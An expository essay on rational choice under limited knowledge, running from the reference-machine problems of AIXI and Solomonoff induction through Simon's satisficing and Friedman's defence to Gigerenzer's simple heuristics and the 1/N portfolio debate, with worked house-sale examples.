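The problem is worse for action. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI by constructing machines on which AIXI performs very badly.

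One of Leike and Hutter's constructions applies to an agent with a limited lifetime. Suppose the agent has two levers and cares about only one pull. We can build a universal computer that reads an extra bit at the start of each program and swaps the levers if the bit is 1. Both values of the bit carry equal weight, so the agent expects the same from either lever, whatever each really does. Using more bits extends this to any fixed lifetime, making every policy count as optimal. They concede that this computer is unnatural, because it has no short programs and has to be rebuilt if the agent's lifetime grows.

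Their second construction, the "dogmatic prior", also works for unlimited lifetimes. Suppose the left lever pays 2 cents a pull and the right lever would pay a dollar. The machine gives about 99 per cent of the weight to a world in which pulling the right lever ends all payments forever. The right lever is then worth at most about 1 cent a pull to the agent, so it pulls the left one. The left lever pays 2 cents in both worlds, so the agent never sees evidence that would change its choice. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, some machine will make AIXI follow it in this way, as long as the policy's expected rewards don't fall too close to zero.

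A predictor with odd starting weights corrects itself because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct its weights. Leike and Hutter mention proposals to make AIXI explore more, which would reduce the problem, but an agent that explores for the sake of exploring is no longer simply maximising expected reward.

These constructions undermine both optimality results. If intelligence is measured with a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value, and any computable policy can score close to the highest. Pareto optimality is trivial because every policy has it. For any policy, there is an environment that rewards exactly the choices it makes, so no other policy can do at least as well in every environment. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", though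 they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

A defender can accept this to some extent. The house owner's expected-utility sum was always relative to her probabilities, and she could still use it to decide whether to wait. But the concession means that two judges who start from different machines can rank the same agents in opposite orders, and the theory gives neither of them a reason to adopt the other's ranking.

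### Measuring simplicity from what an agent already has

Ebtekar and colleagues offer a reply for the case of prediction. They measure a program's length relative to an agent that can look things up, instead of looking for a machine that is simple in some absolute sense. For example, someone who has memorised *Hamlet* needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to retrieve the whole play. They use the term "information vantage point" for everything an agent can draw on, and they model it as a universal computer attached to a store of data. A program counts as short if it is short when written for that computer with that data available.

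This makes the reference machine much less important. If the agent has access to a more suitable computer, its store already contains the interpreter, and a program need only point to it. Suppose the pointer takes 40 bits (an invented figure) and replaces the 1,000-bit interpreter. The source in the earlier example then needs 140 bits, and the error bound falls from 381 to about 49.

The approach also distinguishes the two functions from the 19-point example, f₁(x) = x and the contrived polynomial f₂. A programmer can easily write a program that selects f₁ after seeing only that f(4) = 4. To write one that selects f₂, she would need to have already seen all three observations or to have put equivalent information into her code.

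Their central theorem concerns regret, which is the amount by which one predictor's total log loss exceeds another's. The regret of their version of Solomonoff induction against any rival is at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the agent's store lacks, plus a constant that depends only on the reference computer. For example, a program that already contained next year's football results would beat it. A companion theorem shows that no short program can be expected to create such information, even if it uses random numbers. So nobody can write a program that reliably does much better without knowing something relevant that the agent does not.

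The theorem makes no assumption about where the data come from, and it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. If the world is unpredictable to the agent, the method will predict badly, and so will every other method available to the agent. Built-in assumptions remain, but they come from a different source, since an agent can't choose its information as freely as a theorist chooses a reference machine.

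This answers the objection about prediction well, but it doesn't extend to action. The agent that keeps pulling the left lever predicts its 2 cents perfectly, so its log loss is close to zero and no rival could do much better on the same data. An agent can therefore meet a guarantee about regret without ever discovering the dollar.

### Whether the ideal gives any guidance

Earlier in 2026, Sterkenburg raised doubts about the gold standard that go beyond the choice of machine. One is about the claim that real learning systems approximate it. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a neural network on the output of random programs to make it approximate the standard, and Ebtekar and colleagues see signs that leading AI systems roughly do the same. Sterkenburg objects that this is no achievement, because one can always choose a machine and a time limit that make any computable method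 approximate some version of Solomonoff induction.

Sterkenburg also asks how someone should use the advice to come closer to the ideal. Solomonoff induction's distinctive property is that it eventually learns every computable pattern, and any version that runs on a real computer lacks that property. The theory doesn't indicate which of two such versions will do better over the next thousand predictions. He thinks any reasons for preferring one would look just like reasons for a particular inductive bias.

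His third doubt is about Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. The proof that the method learns every computable pattern requires only that every hypothesis has some weight. It doesn't require giving short programs more weight, so it can't justify the maxim. Without a preference for simplicity, he thinks, the advice amounts to considering as many hypotheses as possible.

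The relativised version partly answers the third doubt, because length now measures how easily an agent can obtain a predictor, and that makes length matter even if the world isn't simple. The second doubt remains, because Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between computing time and data out of their analysis, and they recommend their bound as a target mainly for systems with far more computing power than their rivals.

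So the ideal sets an upper limit on how well a method can do, as it did for the house owner. To choose between two methods she can actually run, she has to compare their results directly or make assumptions about her problem.

### Bennett's least specific policy

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett thinks program length is the wrong thing to measure. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), he argues that what a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so claims about the performance of software alone must be subjective. He sees Leike and Hutter's results as a symptom of this.

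Bennett's own theory starts from a vocabulary, which is a finite list of facts that may or may not be true. A statement is any set of these facts that can all be true at once. A task consists of inputs, which are incomplete descriptions of a situation, and correct outputs, which complete them. An output is correct if it gets the task done to an acceptable degree with an acceptable probability, which Bennett notes is also called satisficing. A policy is a statement that restricts how the inputs may be completed, and it is correct if it allows exactly the correct outputs.

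Many policies may be correct for the cases seen so far, and Bennett chooses among them by weakness. The weakness of a statement is the number of statements in the vocabulary that contain it, including itself. The weakest policy is therefore the least specific one that fits.

Suppose a house owner's vocabulary has three facts: the price is at least $16,000 (P), the buyer pays cash (C), and the buyer needs a loan (L). Cash and a loan exclude each other, which leaves five statements: P, C, L, P with C, and P with L. Every buyer so far has paid cash, and the acceptable sales were those for at least $16,000. Two policies fit this history. "P" has a weakness of 3, since P, P with C, and P with L all contain it, while "P with C" has a weakness of 1. Bennett's rule selects P, which, unlike "P with C", still gives an answer when the first buyer with a loan turns up.

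Weakness differs from brevity. P and C are equally short, but C has a weakness of only 2. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, shows that if a vocabulary had a single word for every possible set of circumstances, every policy could be written in one word. Length would then be no guide to which policy will work in new cases. He reports that in earlier experiments, choosing weak policies over simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent.

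Bennett's proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely. He argues that unequal probabilities would mean the environment favours some goals over others. But equal probabilities are also an assumption, as Wolpert's equal weights are. If every labelling of unseen cases has equal weight, no learner does better than chance. The advantage of weak policies must therefore come from how Bennett's definitions count tasks and policies, and both counts depend on the vocabulary.

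The house sale shows how much the vocabulary matters. If we add the facts "the offer is below $16,000" and "the offer is below $14,000", the weakness of C rises from 2 to 5, while that of P stays at 3, because both facts can hold together with C and neither can hold with P. C now ranks as less specific than P, although nothing about the buyers has changed. This addition doesn't change the choice between "P" and "P with C", but an owner whose vocabulary had no word for price could not state the right policy.

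Bennett recognises much of this. He claims that weakness is optimal only once the vocabulary is fixed. He also describes vocabularies as goal-directed, since engineers design them for a purpose and natural selection favours those that help an organism survive. That makes them built-in assumptions in the sense of step 1. His theory also has an ideal that no finite system can reach, because the upper limit on intelligence requires a vocabulary with a word for everything. He warns that even a large vocabulary could make tasks intractable.

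He also takes the meaning of "acceptable" as given. An output is either correct or incorrect, and a stricter requirement defines a different task. An owner who asks for $17,000 instead of $16,000 has changed her task, and she can't use the theory to decide which of the two she should attempt.

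## The view that satisficing is how limited agents choose

Herbert Simon's theory includes how the threshold is chosen, which Bennett leaves open. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that anyone performs the standard theory's calculations in choices of any complexity. His own evidence in 1955 was also thin. He called it "casual empiricism" and left later research to establish how often people use the procedures he described.

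### The procedure

Simon replaces the scale of utilities with two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. When options arrive one at a time, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Examine the next option and mark it satisfactory if it meets the level.
3. Take the first satisfactory option and stop searching.
4. Lower the level if satisfactory options prove hard to find, and raise it if they prove easy to find.

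Simon gives no formula for adjusting the level. Suppose a house owner starts at $17,000 and lowers her level by $1,000 after two refusals in a row (the figures are invented).

| Day | Offer | Aspiration level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,400 | $17,000 | Refuse |
| 2 | $15,100 | $17,000 | Refuse, then lower the level |
| 3 | $15,800 | $16,000 | Refuse |
| 4 | $16,100 | $16,000 | Accept |

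She has made four comparisons and one subtraction, without estimating the probability of any later offer. She has also sold for $300 less than the first buyer would have paid.

Options often differ in more than one respect. Simon describes a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, with no common measure for them. Expected utility theory requires her to put all four on a single scale. Simon instead gives each its own aspiration level, and a job passes only if it meets every one. Likewise, the house owner might want at least $16,000 and payment within 30 days. An offer of $16,100 in 20 days then passes and one of $19,000 in 90 days fails, without her having to work out what two months' delay is worth to her.

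Taken strictly, this rule also excludes an offer of $40,000 in 31 days. An owner who would gladly accept that offer can trade money against time, at least roughly. Separate levels for money and time therefore describe an owner well only where she has no rate of exchange between them.

Simon treats uncertain results in the same way. An option passes only if every outcome the decision-maker thinks possible is satisfactory. If a buyer offers $18,000 but will withdraw if his bank refuses him a loan, the owner turns him down without asking how likely a refusal is. She doesn't have to estimate that probability, which she may be unable to do, but the rule is very cautious, since she would also turn him down if banks refused only one such loan in a thousand.

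Real people may respond differently. Simon gave some students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, and nobody could compute the odds. They disliked that option but were reluctant to choose among the others he had listed. Instead, they tried to invent safer ones.

### Where the aspiration level comes from

One objection is that the procedure can be no better than the level. An owner who starts at $10,000 will take the first offer, and one who starts at $30,000 may turn away every serious buyer for months. Simon's answer is that the level changes with experience, though he admitted that this was a "vague principle". Over a series of similar decisions, the level should therefore tend towards what the environment offers. Psychologists had been using the idea since the 1930s, when Dembo and Lewin wrote about levels of aspiration, as Artinger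 and colleagues note.

This adjustment makes the owner likely to sell eventually, but not necessarily at a good price. If she had cut her level by $2,000 after the second day, she would have sold on the third day for $15,800. Her starting level, the size of her cuts and the number of refusals she tolerates all reflect assumptions about the market, even if she has never thought about them.

She could also respond to failure by keeping her level at $17,000 and widening her search, perhaps by advertising in the next town. Simon calls an agent more persistent the more it widens its search instead of lowering its level. If she knew what it cost to find each further buyer, and could measure that cost on the same scale as the price, the question of how persistent to be would have an answer. She could find it using optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics that deals with when to end a search.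 The central argument of Simon's 1955 paper is that people generally don't know these costs.

Simon did not reject ideal standards altogether. He accepted that a person might adjust her aspiration level by a rational process, and that comparing the rationality of two procedures usually requires a broader standard that covers both. This is close to the defenders' distinction between judging a procedure and following one. He differed from them mainly in wanting to study the limited models in their own right, because they apply to agents who lack the knowledge that the broader standard requires.

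### Better offers

Critics also ask why anyone would refuse a better option that is already available. Simon's main reply is that offers may arrive one at a time. This doesn't cover a seller who has two offers at once, but in his formal version of the house sale, an owner who receives several acceptable offers on the same day takes the highest. Her aspiration level determines only whether she waits for another day.

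He also replies that the two values may approximate her utility fairly well. If she needs $15,000 to clear a debt and has little use for more, then $16,000 and $25,000 are almost equally good to her. This defends the model, but it makes the satisficer an approximate maximiser of a utility function with a sharp bend in it, so it can't also support the claim that she is doing something different from maximising.

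Artinger and colleagues report that Simon later thought "best so far" summarized satisficing better than "good enough". The phrase is accurate for a single attribute and a fixed level, because every earlier offer fell short of the level, so the first one to reach it must be the highest yet. It stops being accurate once the level falls. The owner in the table, for example, accepted $16,100 after refusing $16,400.

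Simon would not have called her irrational for that. He wrote in 1985 that "bounded rationality is not irrationality". Artinger and colleagues contrast this view with that of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who kept the standard theory as the norm and treated departures from it as errors. Simon thought the theory's conditions often did not hold, so a departure from it need not be a mistake. The owner, for example, did not know on the first day that nobody would offer more than $16,400 in the next three days.

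### An animal that looks for food

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon turned from the chooser to the environment and asked how simple a method of choosing could be and still keep an animal alive. The biologist Nigel Franks gives a full account of Simon's model in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies* (1994) because, he argues, his own field had neglected it.

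The animal needs only food. It lives on a network of paths, and a few of the junctions, scattered at random, hold one meal each. It wanders at random until it sees a meal, goes there and eats. If it has time to spare before it must search again, it rests. Four numbers describe its situation:

- p, the share of junctions that hold food;
- d, the number of paths that lead on from each junction;
- v, the number of moves ahead that the animal can see;
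- H, the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves.

Each move brings d^v new junctions into view, and the chance that none of them holds food is (1 − p)^(d^v). The animal has to spot a meal within H − v moves, because it may need another v moves to get there. Its chance of starving before the next meal is therefore

Q = (1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v).

Suppose one junction in 10,000 holds food, ten paths lead on from each junction, the animal sees three moves ahead, and H − v is 100. Each move then reveals 1,000 new junctions and gives the animal a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing food. Over 100 moves, its chance of starving is about 1 in 22,000. An animal that could not see ahead would have about a 1 per cent chance of surviving.

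This calculation has no utility function and determines only whether the animal eats in time. Simon wrote that such an organism has "neither the senses nor the wits" to discover an optimal path, and that it requires only a path that meets all its needs at some specified level. If the animal also needed water, it would not have to decide how much food a drink was worth, as long as it could find both in time.

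The animal survives with so little thought because its environment is favourable. If five paths led on from each junction instead of ten, the animal would starve 29 per cent of the time. If one junction in ten held food, even the blind animal would starve only once in about 38,000 searches. Its body also matters. Raising H − v from 100 to 133 lowers the risk of starving to about 1 in 600,000, and seeing four moves ahead instead of three lowers it to less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also shows how much sight matters where food is rare. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's thinking about bounded rationality.

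However, the formula assumes that the paths keep branching to new places and never rejoin. On an ordinary square grid, an animal that could see three steps ahead would discover at most seven new junctions with each move. With food as rare as before, it would starve about 93 per cent of the time.

The food in Simon's model also stays in place, follows no pattern, and attracts no rivals. Franks says the social scientist Fred Emery later classed this as the simplest of four kinds of environment, because there is nothing in it to learn. In the other kinds, resources lie in patterns, competitors look for the same resources, or the environment keeps changing. So a rule such as "wander until you see food" has a built-in assumption about the world, and may fail badly where that assumption is false.

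The biologists David Stephens and John Krebs objected that competition should favour the efficient over the merely sufficient. Their objection has some force, because over 1,000 meals a risk of 1 in 22,000 per meal adds up to about 4.4 per cent, while a risk of 1 in 600,000 adds up to less than 0.2 per cent, so the animal with the lower risk should leave more descendants. Franks grants the point but replies that the environment still limits how good any animal's decisions can be. The objection also concerns what natural selection does over many generations, and even if selection produced the best possible rule for wandering, an animal that followed it would still take the first meal it saw.

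### Chess and the limits of calculation

Unlike the house owner and the animal, a chess player has all the information, but still can't find the best move by working through the roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games. A computer that played through a billion billion games every second would need about 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Shortcuts reduce the work enormously, but not enough to make a complete solution feasible.

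Simon estimated that, from a position in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each side could go in about 10²⁴ ways, which amounts to about 32 choices at every turn. When he instead searched for a good move in two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

The chess player starts with a rough idea of which positions are clearly won. She picks a move that might lead to one of them and considers her opponent's replies. If she finds a reply that spoils the plan, she drops the move and tries another. If she finds none, she plays the move. She only needs to notice when a position has changed from won to drawn or lost, so she doesn't have to give each position an exact value. Similarly, a player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without looking for a second one.

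Two positions are a small test, and Simon presented his figures as a rough estimate. The method also depends on chess players being able to recognise many won positions long before the end of the game. If winning positions looked just like losing ones until the last move, stopping at a "clearly won" position would save no work.

### Two routes

The fact that nobody can play perfect chess does not show that players must satisfice in this way. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon said that people who can't find the best solution to their real problem can either find the best solution for a simplified world or find a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He called both satisficing, although only the second requires an aspiration level, and he held that neither is better in general.

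In chess, a player takes the first route by pretending that the game ends a few moves from now, scoring each final position by, say, the pieces left on the board, and choosing the best move in that shortened game. Simon discussed this kind of planning horizon in 1955, and most later chess programs have worked in a similar way. A player who looks for a clearly won position takes the second route.

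In the three-day house sale, which route earns more depends on how accurate the owner's model is. The ideal policy is calculated for a simplified world in which offers of $12,000, $16,000 and $20,000 are equally likely. If they are, it earns $444 more on average than a fixed threshold of $16,000. If the true chances are 50, 40 and 10 per cent, the same policy, which accepts only $20,000 on the first day, averages $16,040, while the fixed threshold averages $16,200. To choose the better route in advance, the owner would have to know how wrong her model was, in which case she could correct it.

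A limited agent needs built-in assumptions on either route. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) opens with a passage in which Simon says that reason can operate only once it has a suitable set of premises, including values to achieve and facts about the world. These premises go into the model on the first route, and into the aspiration level and the choice of where to look on the second.

### Friedman's "as if" defence

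Milton Friedman gave economists a reply in 1953. He argued that a theory's assumptions are never realistic, and that it should be judged by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose. On this view, economists may model people as if they maximised utility, however people actually decide. His best-known example is an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he knew the equations for the balls' motion.

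The house sale gives this argument some support. The ideal seller and the owner with a fixed threshold of $16,000 behave identically unless the first day's offer is $16,000, which only the ideal seller refuses. An economist who assumed that every owner followed the ideal policy would overestimate the average price by only about 2.5 per cent.

Simon answered in a 1959 passage that Artinger and colleagues quote. He agreed that once an organism has adapted perfectly, its behaviour depends only on its goals and environment, so an observer can ignore how it works inside. But to predict what it will do in the short run, or in a complex environment that changes quickly, the observer needs to know how it adapts. Suppose a town's main employer closes and every buyer cuts his offer by a fifth. An ideal seller who hears the news lowers her threshold the same day. The owner in the table lowers hers only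 after she has refused two buyers, and until then the maximising model predicts sales that don't take place.

How well this reply works depends on what one wants to predict. Artinger and colleagues also describe a result by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, who found in 1993 that a market can allocate goods efficiently even if its traders bid at random within their budgets. This supports Friedman, because it means a theory that assumes people maximise can be right about a market in which nobody does. But it also means that the theory's success with markets is no evidence that individual people maximise, so Friedman's defence doesn't conflict with Simon's claim about how people choose.

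Friedman was content to leave that question to others. Simon complained in his Nobel lecture that Friedman and other leading economists had offered the study of actual decisions full independence, provided it did not claim to be closely related to economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this separation to Paul Samuelson, whose theory dealt with the choices people make and deliberately left out their reasoning. Simon saw that omission as the theory's flaw. He thought it left economists unable to explain even some of their own subject matter, because most of the problems that a firm's internal organisation exists to solve would disappear if everyone in the firm were perfectly rational.

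## The view that simple rules can beat optimal ones

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues such as Peter Todd and Henry Brighton deny that simple rules are merely a compromise for agents who lack information or time. Simple rules look like a compromise in Simon's account, which explains satisficing by what agents cannot know or compute in the environments they face. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the usual account as an accuracy-effort trade-off, in which people accept worse answers to save effort. They argue that a simple rule sometimes gives the more accurate answer, so an agent could have reason to use it even if thinking took no effort.

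A rule's accuracy depends on the environment. A baseball player can catch a high ball by fixing his gaze on it and running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He doesn't need to estimate the ball's speed, its spin or the wind. But this rule works only once the ball is high in the air. Gigerenzer and his colleagues call the fit between a procedure and its environment ecological rationality.

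### Bias and variance

They use statistics to explain how a simple rule can be more accurate. Suppose a house owner wants to predict the next bid (the figures are invented). Bids vary around a true average of $16,500, which she doesn't know. The variance is 4 when bids are measured in thousands of dollars, so a typical bid is about $2,000 from the average.

One method is to take the mean of n past bids. This is right on average, but any particular set of bids will be a little too high or too low, and the expected squared error of the mean is 4/n. Another method is to guess $16,000 whatever the past bids were. That guess is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. With four past bids, the mean's expected squared error is 1, four times as large. The two methods are equally good with 16 bids, and the mean is better only with more.

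The general formula is

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average prediction over all the samples it might have received. Variance measures how far its predictions scatter around that average from sample to sample. Noise is the variation in the next case that no method can predict. For the next bid, the noise is 4.

| Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
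|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 4 past bids | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Always $16,000 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Mean of 100 past bids | 0 | 0.04 | 4 | 4.04 |

The guess of $16,000 is a false built-in assumption, but an owner with few records still predicts better by making it. The no-free-lunch theorems imply only that a learner needs some assumption. The decomposition shows that a stronger assumption can improve predictions if it is close enough to the truth. If the owner had guessed $14,500, her squared error would be 4, and the mean of just two bids would be more accurate.

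Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of different degrees to random samples of 30 observations. Higher-degree curves fitted their own samples better, but fourth-degree curves were best at predicting new observations. They then made up a temperature pattern that followed a third-degree polynomial exactly. A tenth-degree curve can reproduce that pattern and a second-degree curve cannot, but the second-degree curves still predicted better because they varied less between samples.

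### Take-the-best

The rule that Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied most closely is take-the-best, which he and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996. People can use it to judge which of two things has more of something, such as which of two cities has more people. They rely on cues, which are yes-or-no facts about each city. A cue's validity is the proportion of correct answers it gives among the pairs of cities it tells apart. If only one city has an airport in each of 50 pairs, and that city has more people in 40 of them, the airport cue has a validity of 0.8.

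The rule has three parts:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Infer that the city with the "yes" on that cue is larger.

Here is an invented example:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football team in the top league | 0.9 | No | No |
| International airport | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| University | 0.7 | No | Yes |

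The football cue comes first, but neither city has a team, so the person moves on to the airport cue. City A has an airport and city B doesn't, so she stops and answers "A" without looking up the universities.

Two other methods use all three cues. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each city, which produces a tie here. Multiple regression estimates a weight for each cue from past cases, allowing for overlap between the cues, and adds up the weights. The three methods can give different answers. If city A had the only football team, and city B had the only airport and university, take-the-best would choose A and tallying would choose B.

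### Tests against regression and more flexible methods

Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of these methods on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Half of the data sets came from a regression textbook. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers used cross-validation, testing each method on cases it had not learned from.

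Regression best fit the cases it was trained on but predicted new ones least accurately. On average, take-the-best predicted most accurately and tallying came second. Take-the-best used only 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two used 7.7. Gigerenzer's group had expected take-the-best to be a little less accurate because it was simple. The experienced decision theorists they asked usually guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

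Regression can only add up weighted cues, so a more flexible method might have done better. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with four such methods: a neural network, two that judge a new case by its similarity to old ones, and one that builds decision trees. The task was again to pick the larger of two cities. Take-the-best matched or beat all four when the methods had learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind when they had learned from more.

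Brighton later noticed that Chater's group had included the training cities in the test, which favours any method that memorises them. When he tested only on new cases, take-the-best beat its rivals at every sample size. He found the same general pattern in the 20 data sets.

Simple rules can lose their advantage as data accumulate. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed one of the 20 data sets, in which the task is to say which of two houses sold for more, using ten cues such as the number of bedrooms. The 22 houses make 231 pairs. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after training on 20 pairs, but worse after training on 100. We would expect this from the decomposition, because variance shrinks as the sample grows and bias doesn't.

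### Why ignoring cues can help

Take-the-best could have succeeded simply because the world is as simple as the rule. Ignoring every cue after the first one that distinguishes two cities provably loses nothing if each cue's correct weight is larger than all the later weights combined, as with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The later cues together can then never outweigh the first.

Gigerenzer and Brighton think this is not the main reason. They compared take-the-best with a more thorough version that recalculates the validities at each step. After the first cue, the thorough version calculates how well each remaining cue does on only the pairs of cities that the first cue leaves undecided. This allows for overlap between cues but leaves less data at each step. In an invented example, the first cue separates 60 of 100 training pairs and the second separates 25 of the other 40, so the order of all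 later cues depends on 15 pairs.

On the city task, the thorough version did no better than the neural network and the other complicated methods, and it did worse than take-the-best. The cues in that task overlap, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.54, so take-the-best treats them as more independent than they are. It still predicts better because a rough order estimated from all the data varies less from sample to sample than a refined order estimated from small parts of it.

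The thorough version can also win. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which take-the-best has no bias. In one, the cues were all closely tied to the right answer but differed in how often they separated a pair, and take-the-best did better. In the other, the cues were unrelated to each other and had weights like 4, 2 and 1, and the thorough version did better. Take-the-best lost in the environment where the proof seemed to imply it would do well, because the proof concerns bias and variance decided both results.

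### Dividing money equally

Investment is the best-known case outside psychology. In 1952 the American economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets for the best balance between expected return and variance. An investor who uses his method for 25 assets has to estimate 350 numbers from past prices: 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which measure how the assets move together. The simple alternative is to put 1/N of the money into each of N assets, which requires no estimates. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that Markowitz himself did this with his retirement savings.

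In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared equal division with 14 models, including Markowitz's and several designed to cope with estimation errors, on seven sets of monthly returns. None of the models was consistently better than equal division on the Sharpe ratio, the certainty equivalent or turnover. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of returns. The certainty equivalent is the safe return that an investor would find just as good as the risky portfolio. Turnover is the amount of trading a strategy requires.

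*1/N* (2006), an earlier draft by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, uses an example to show how much damage a small estimation error can do. Two assets both have an expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, with a correlation of 0.99. Since they are alike, the best policy is to put half the money in each. But if an investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9 per cent, Markowitz's formula gives weights of 635 per cent for the first asset and −535 per cent for the second. With $10,000, she would sell $53,500 of the second asset short and buy $63,500 of the first. Her true expected return would still be 8 per cent, but the standard deviation of her return would rise from 20 to about 26 per cent.

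DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data Markowitz's method would need to beat equal division, using figures typical of the American stock market. It would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and about 6,000 months for 50. Investors usually use 60 or 120 months. The models designed to cope with estimation error needed only moderately less data.

Gigerenzer popularised the second figure by telling readers that an investor with fifty funds would have to wait about five hundred years. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, objects that the research behind this claim is less clear-cut. According to the draft, its purpose was to use equal division only as a benchmark, not to recommend it. The draft also states that optimisation should win when the record is long, the assets are few, and the best portfolio really is much better than the equal one.

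### The defence of optimisation

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argue that the models had poor inputs, because estimating expected returns from a short recent period often gives implausible numbers. Using longer periods, they found that optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, add that an investor with even a modest ability to forecast returns gains substantially from optimising.

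Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original test with data extended to 2023. More strategies beat equal division than in the original study, but none did so on every data set and every measure. Two of their data sets show how unstable the winners are. One consists of ten American industries plus the whole market, and the other of portfolios of companies grouped by size and by book value relative to market price, plus four broad market factors. The numbers are monthly Sharpe ratios.

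| Strategy | Industries | Size and book value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.221 | 0.194 |
| Markowitz, with hindsight | 0.547 | 0.695 |
| Markowitz, from the previous 120 months | 0.065 | 0.422 |
| A Bayesian model based on asset-pricing theory | 0.337 | −0.009 |

Markowitz's method did badly on the first data set and well on the second, and the Bayesian model did the reverse. An investor who used only one data set to choose between them would have picked the method that did worse on the other. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li tries to avoid the bias that comes from relying on a few data sets by judging each strategy on its overall results across many. The test covers 13 strategies that others had claimed were better than equal division.

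The two sides disagree more about which assumptions to use in optimisation than about optimisation itself. Kritzman and colleagues assume that long-run averages are a fair guide to future returns. An investor who divides her money equally acts as though all the assets were alike, since equal division would then be optimal. She avoids estimation error by letting the list of funds she is given determine her allocation. She puts two thirds of her money in shares if the list has two share funds and one bond fund, but one third if it has one share fund and two bond funds.

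### Aspiration levels with little data

Neither take-the-best nor equal division uses an aspiration level. Someone who uses take-the-best stops at the first sufficient reason, whereas a satisficer stops at the first sufficient option. The success of these rules is therefore not direct evidence for satisficing, but the same reasoning about variance applies to satisficing too.

In the three-day house sale, offers of $12,000, $16,000 and $20,000 are equally likely, and an owner with a fixed threshold of $16,000 averages $17,778. A second owner doesn't know the odds. She has seen one past bid and chooses the policy that would be best if every future offer equaled it. If the bid was $12,000, she takes the first offer of any size and averages $16,000. If it was $16,000, she behaves like the first owner. If it was $20,000, she holds out for that amount until the last day and averages $18,222. Each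 bid was equally likely, so her overall average is $17,333, which is $444 less than that of the first owner, who satisfices. With two past bids to calculate from, the second owner averages about $17,827, slightly more than the first.

The satisficer's threshold happens to be in a good place, but even an arbitrary level can help, as Gigerenzer and Brighton mention. Suppose two buyers come in random order, each with one offer, and the owner has to accept or refuse the first offer before she hears the second. If both offers are above her level, she takes the first, and if both are below it, she ends up with the second. In either case, she gets the higher offer half of the time. But if her level lies between the two offers, she always gets the higher one. If q is the probability that it lies between them, she gets the higher offer with probability ½ + q/2. When q is 0.3, that is 65 per cent,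 without her estimating anything. The gain disappears if her level is so far from the market that it never lies between the two offers.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues accept that simple rules sometimes beat regression, but deny that these rules succeed because they ignore information. They show that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of Bayesian inference, in which a learner combines the data with a prior belief about the weights of the cues.

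The model for tallying assumes that the learner already knows which way each cue points, so no weight is negative. Under her prior, the weights are probably small, and a number η sets how small. If η is very large, the prior hardly matters and the learner gets the weights that regression would give, apart from the restriction on their signs. If η is close to zero, the prior allows only tiny weights. She can't tell one tiny weight from another using the training data, so each expected weight stays at its prior value of about 0.8η. All the cues then count equally, and the result is tallying, since the choice depends only on which side has the larger total and not on how small the weights are.

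A second model deals with take-the-best. Its prior concerns the overlap between cues, and as the prior becomes stronger, the learner increasingly judges each cue on its own. In the limit, a cue with validity v gets the weight 2v − 1. In the two-city example, the football cue contributes nothing because neither city has a team, the airport contributes 0.6 in favour of A, and the university contributes 0.4 in favour of B. A learner who follows the largest single contribution answers "A", as take-the-best does.

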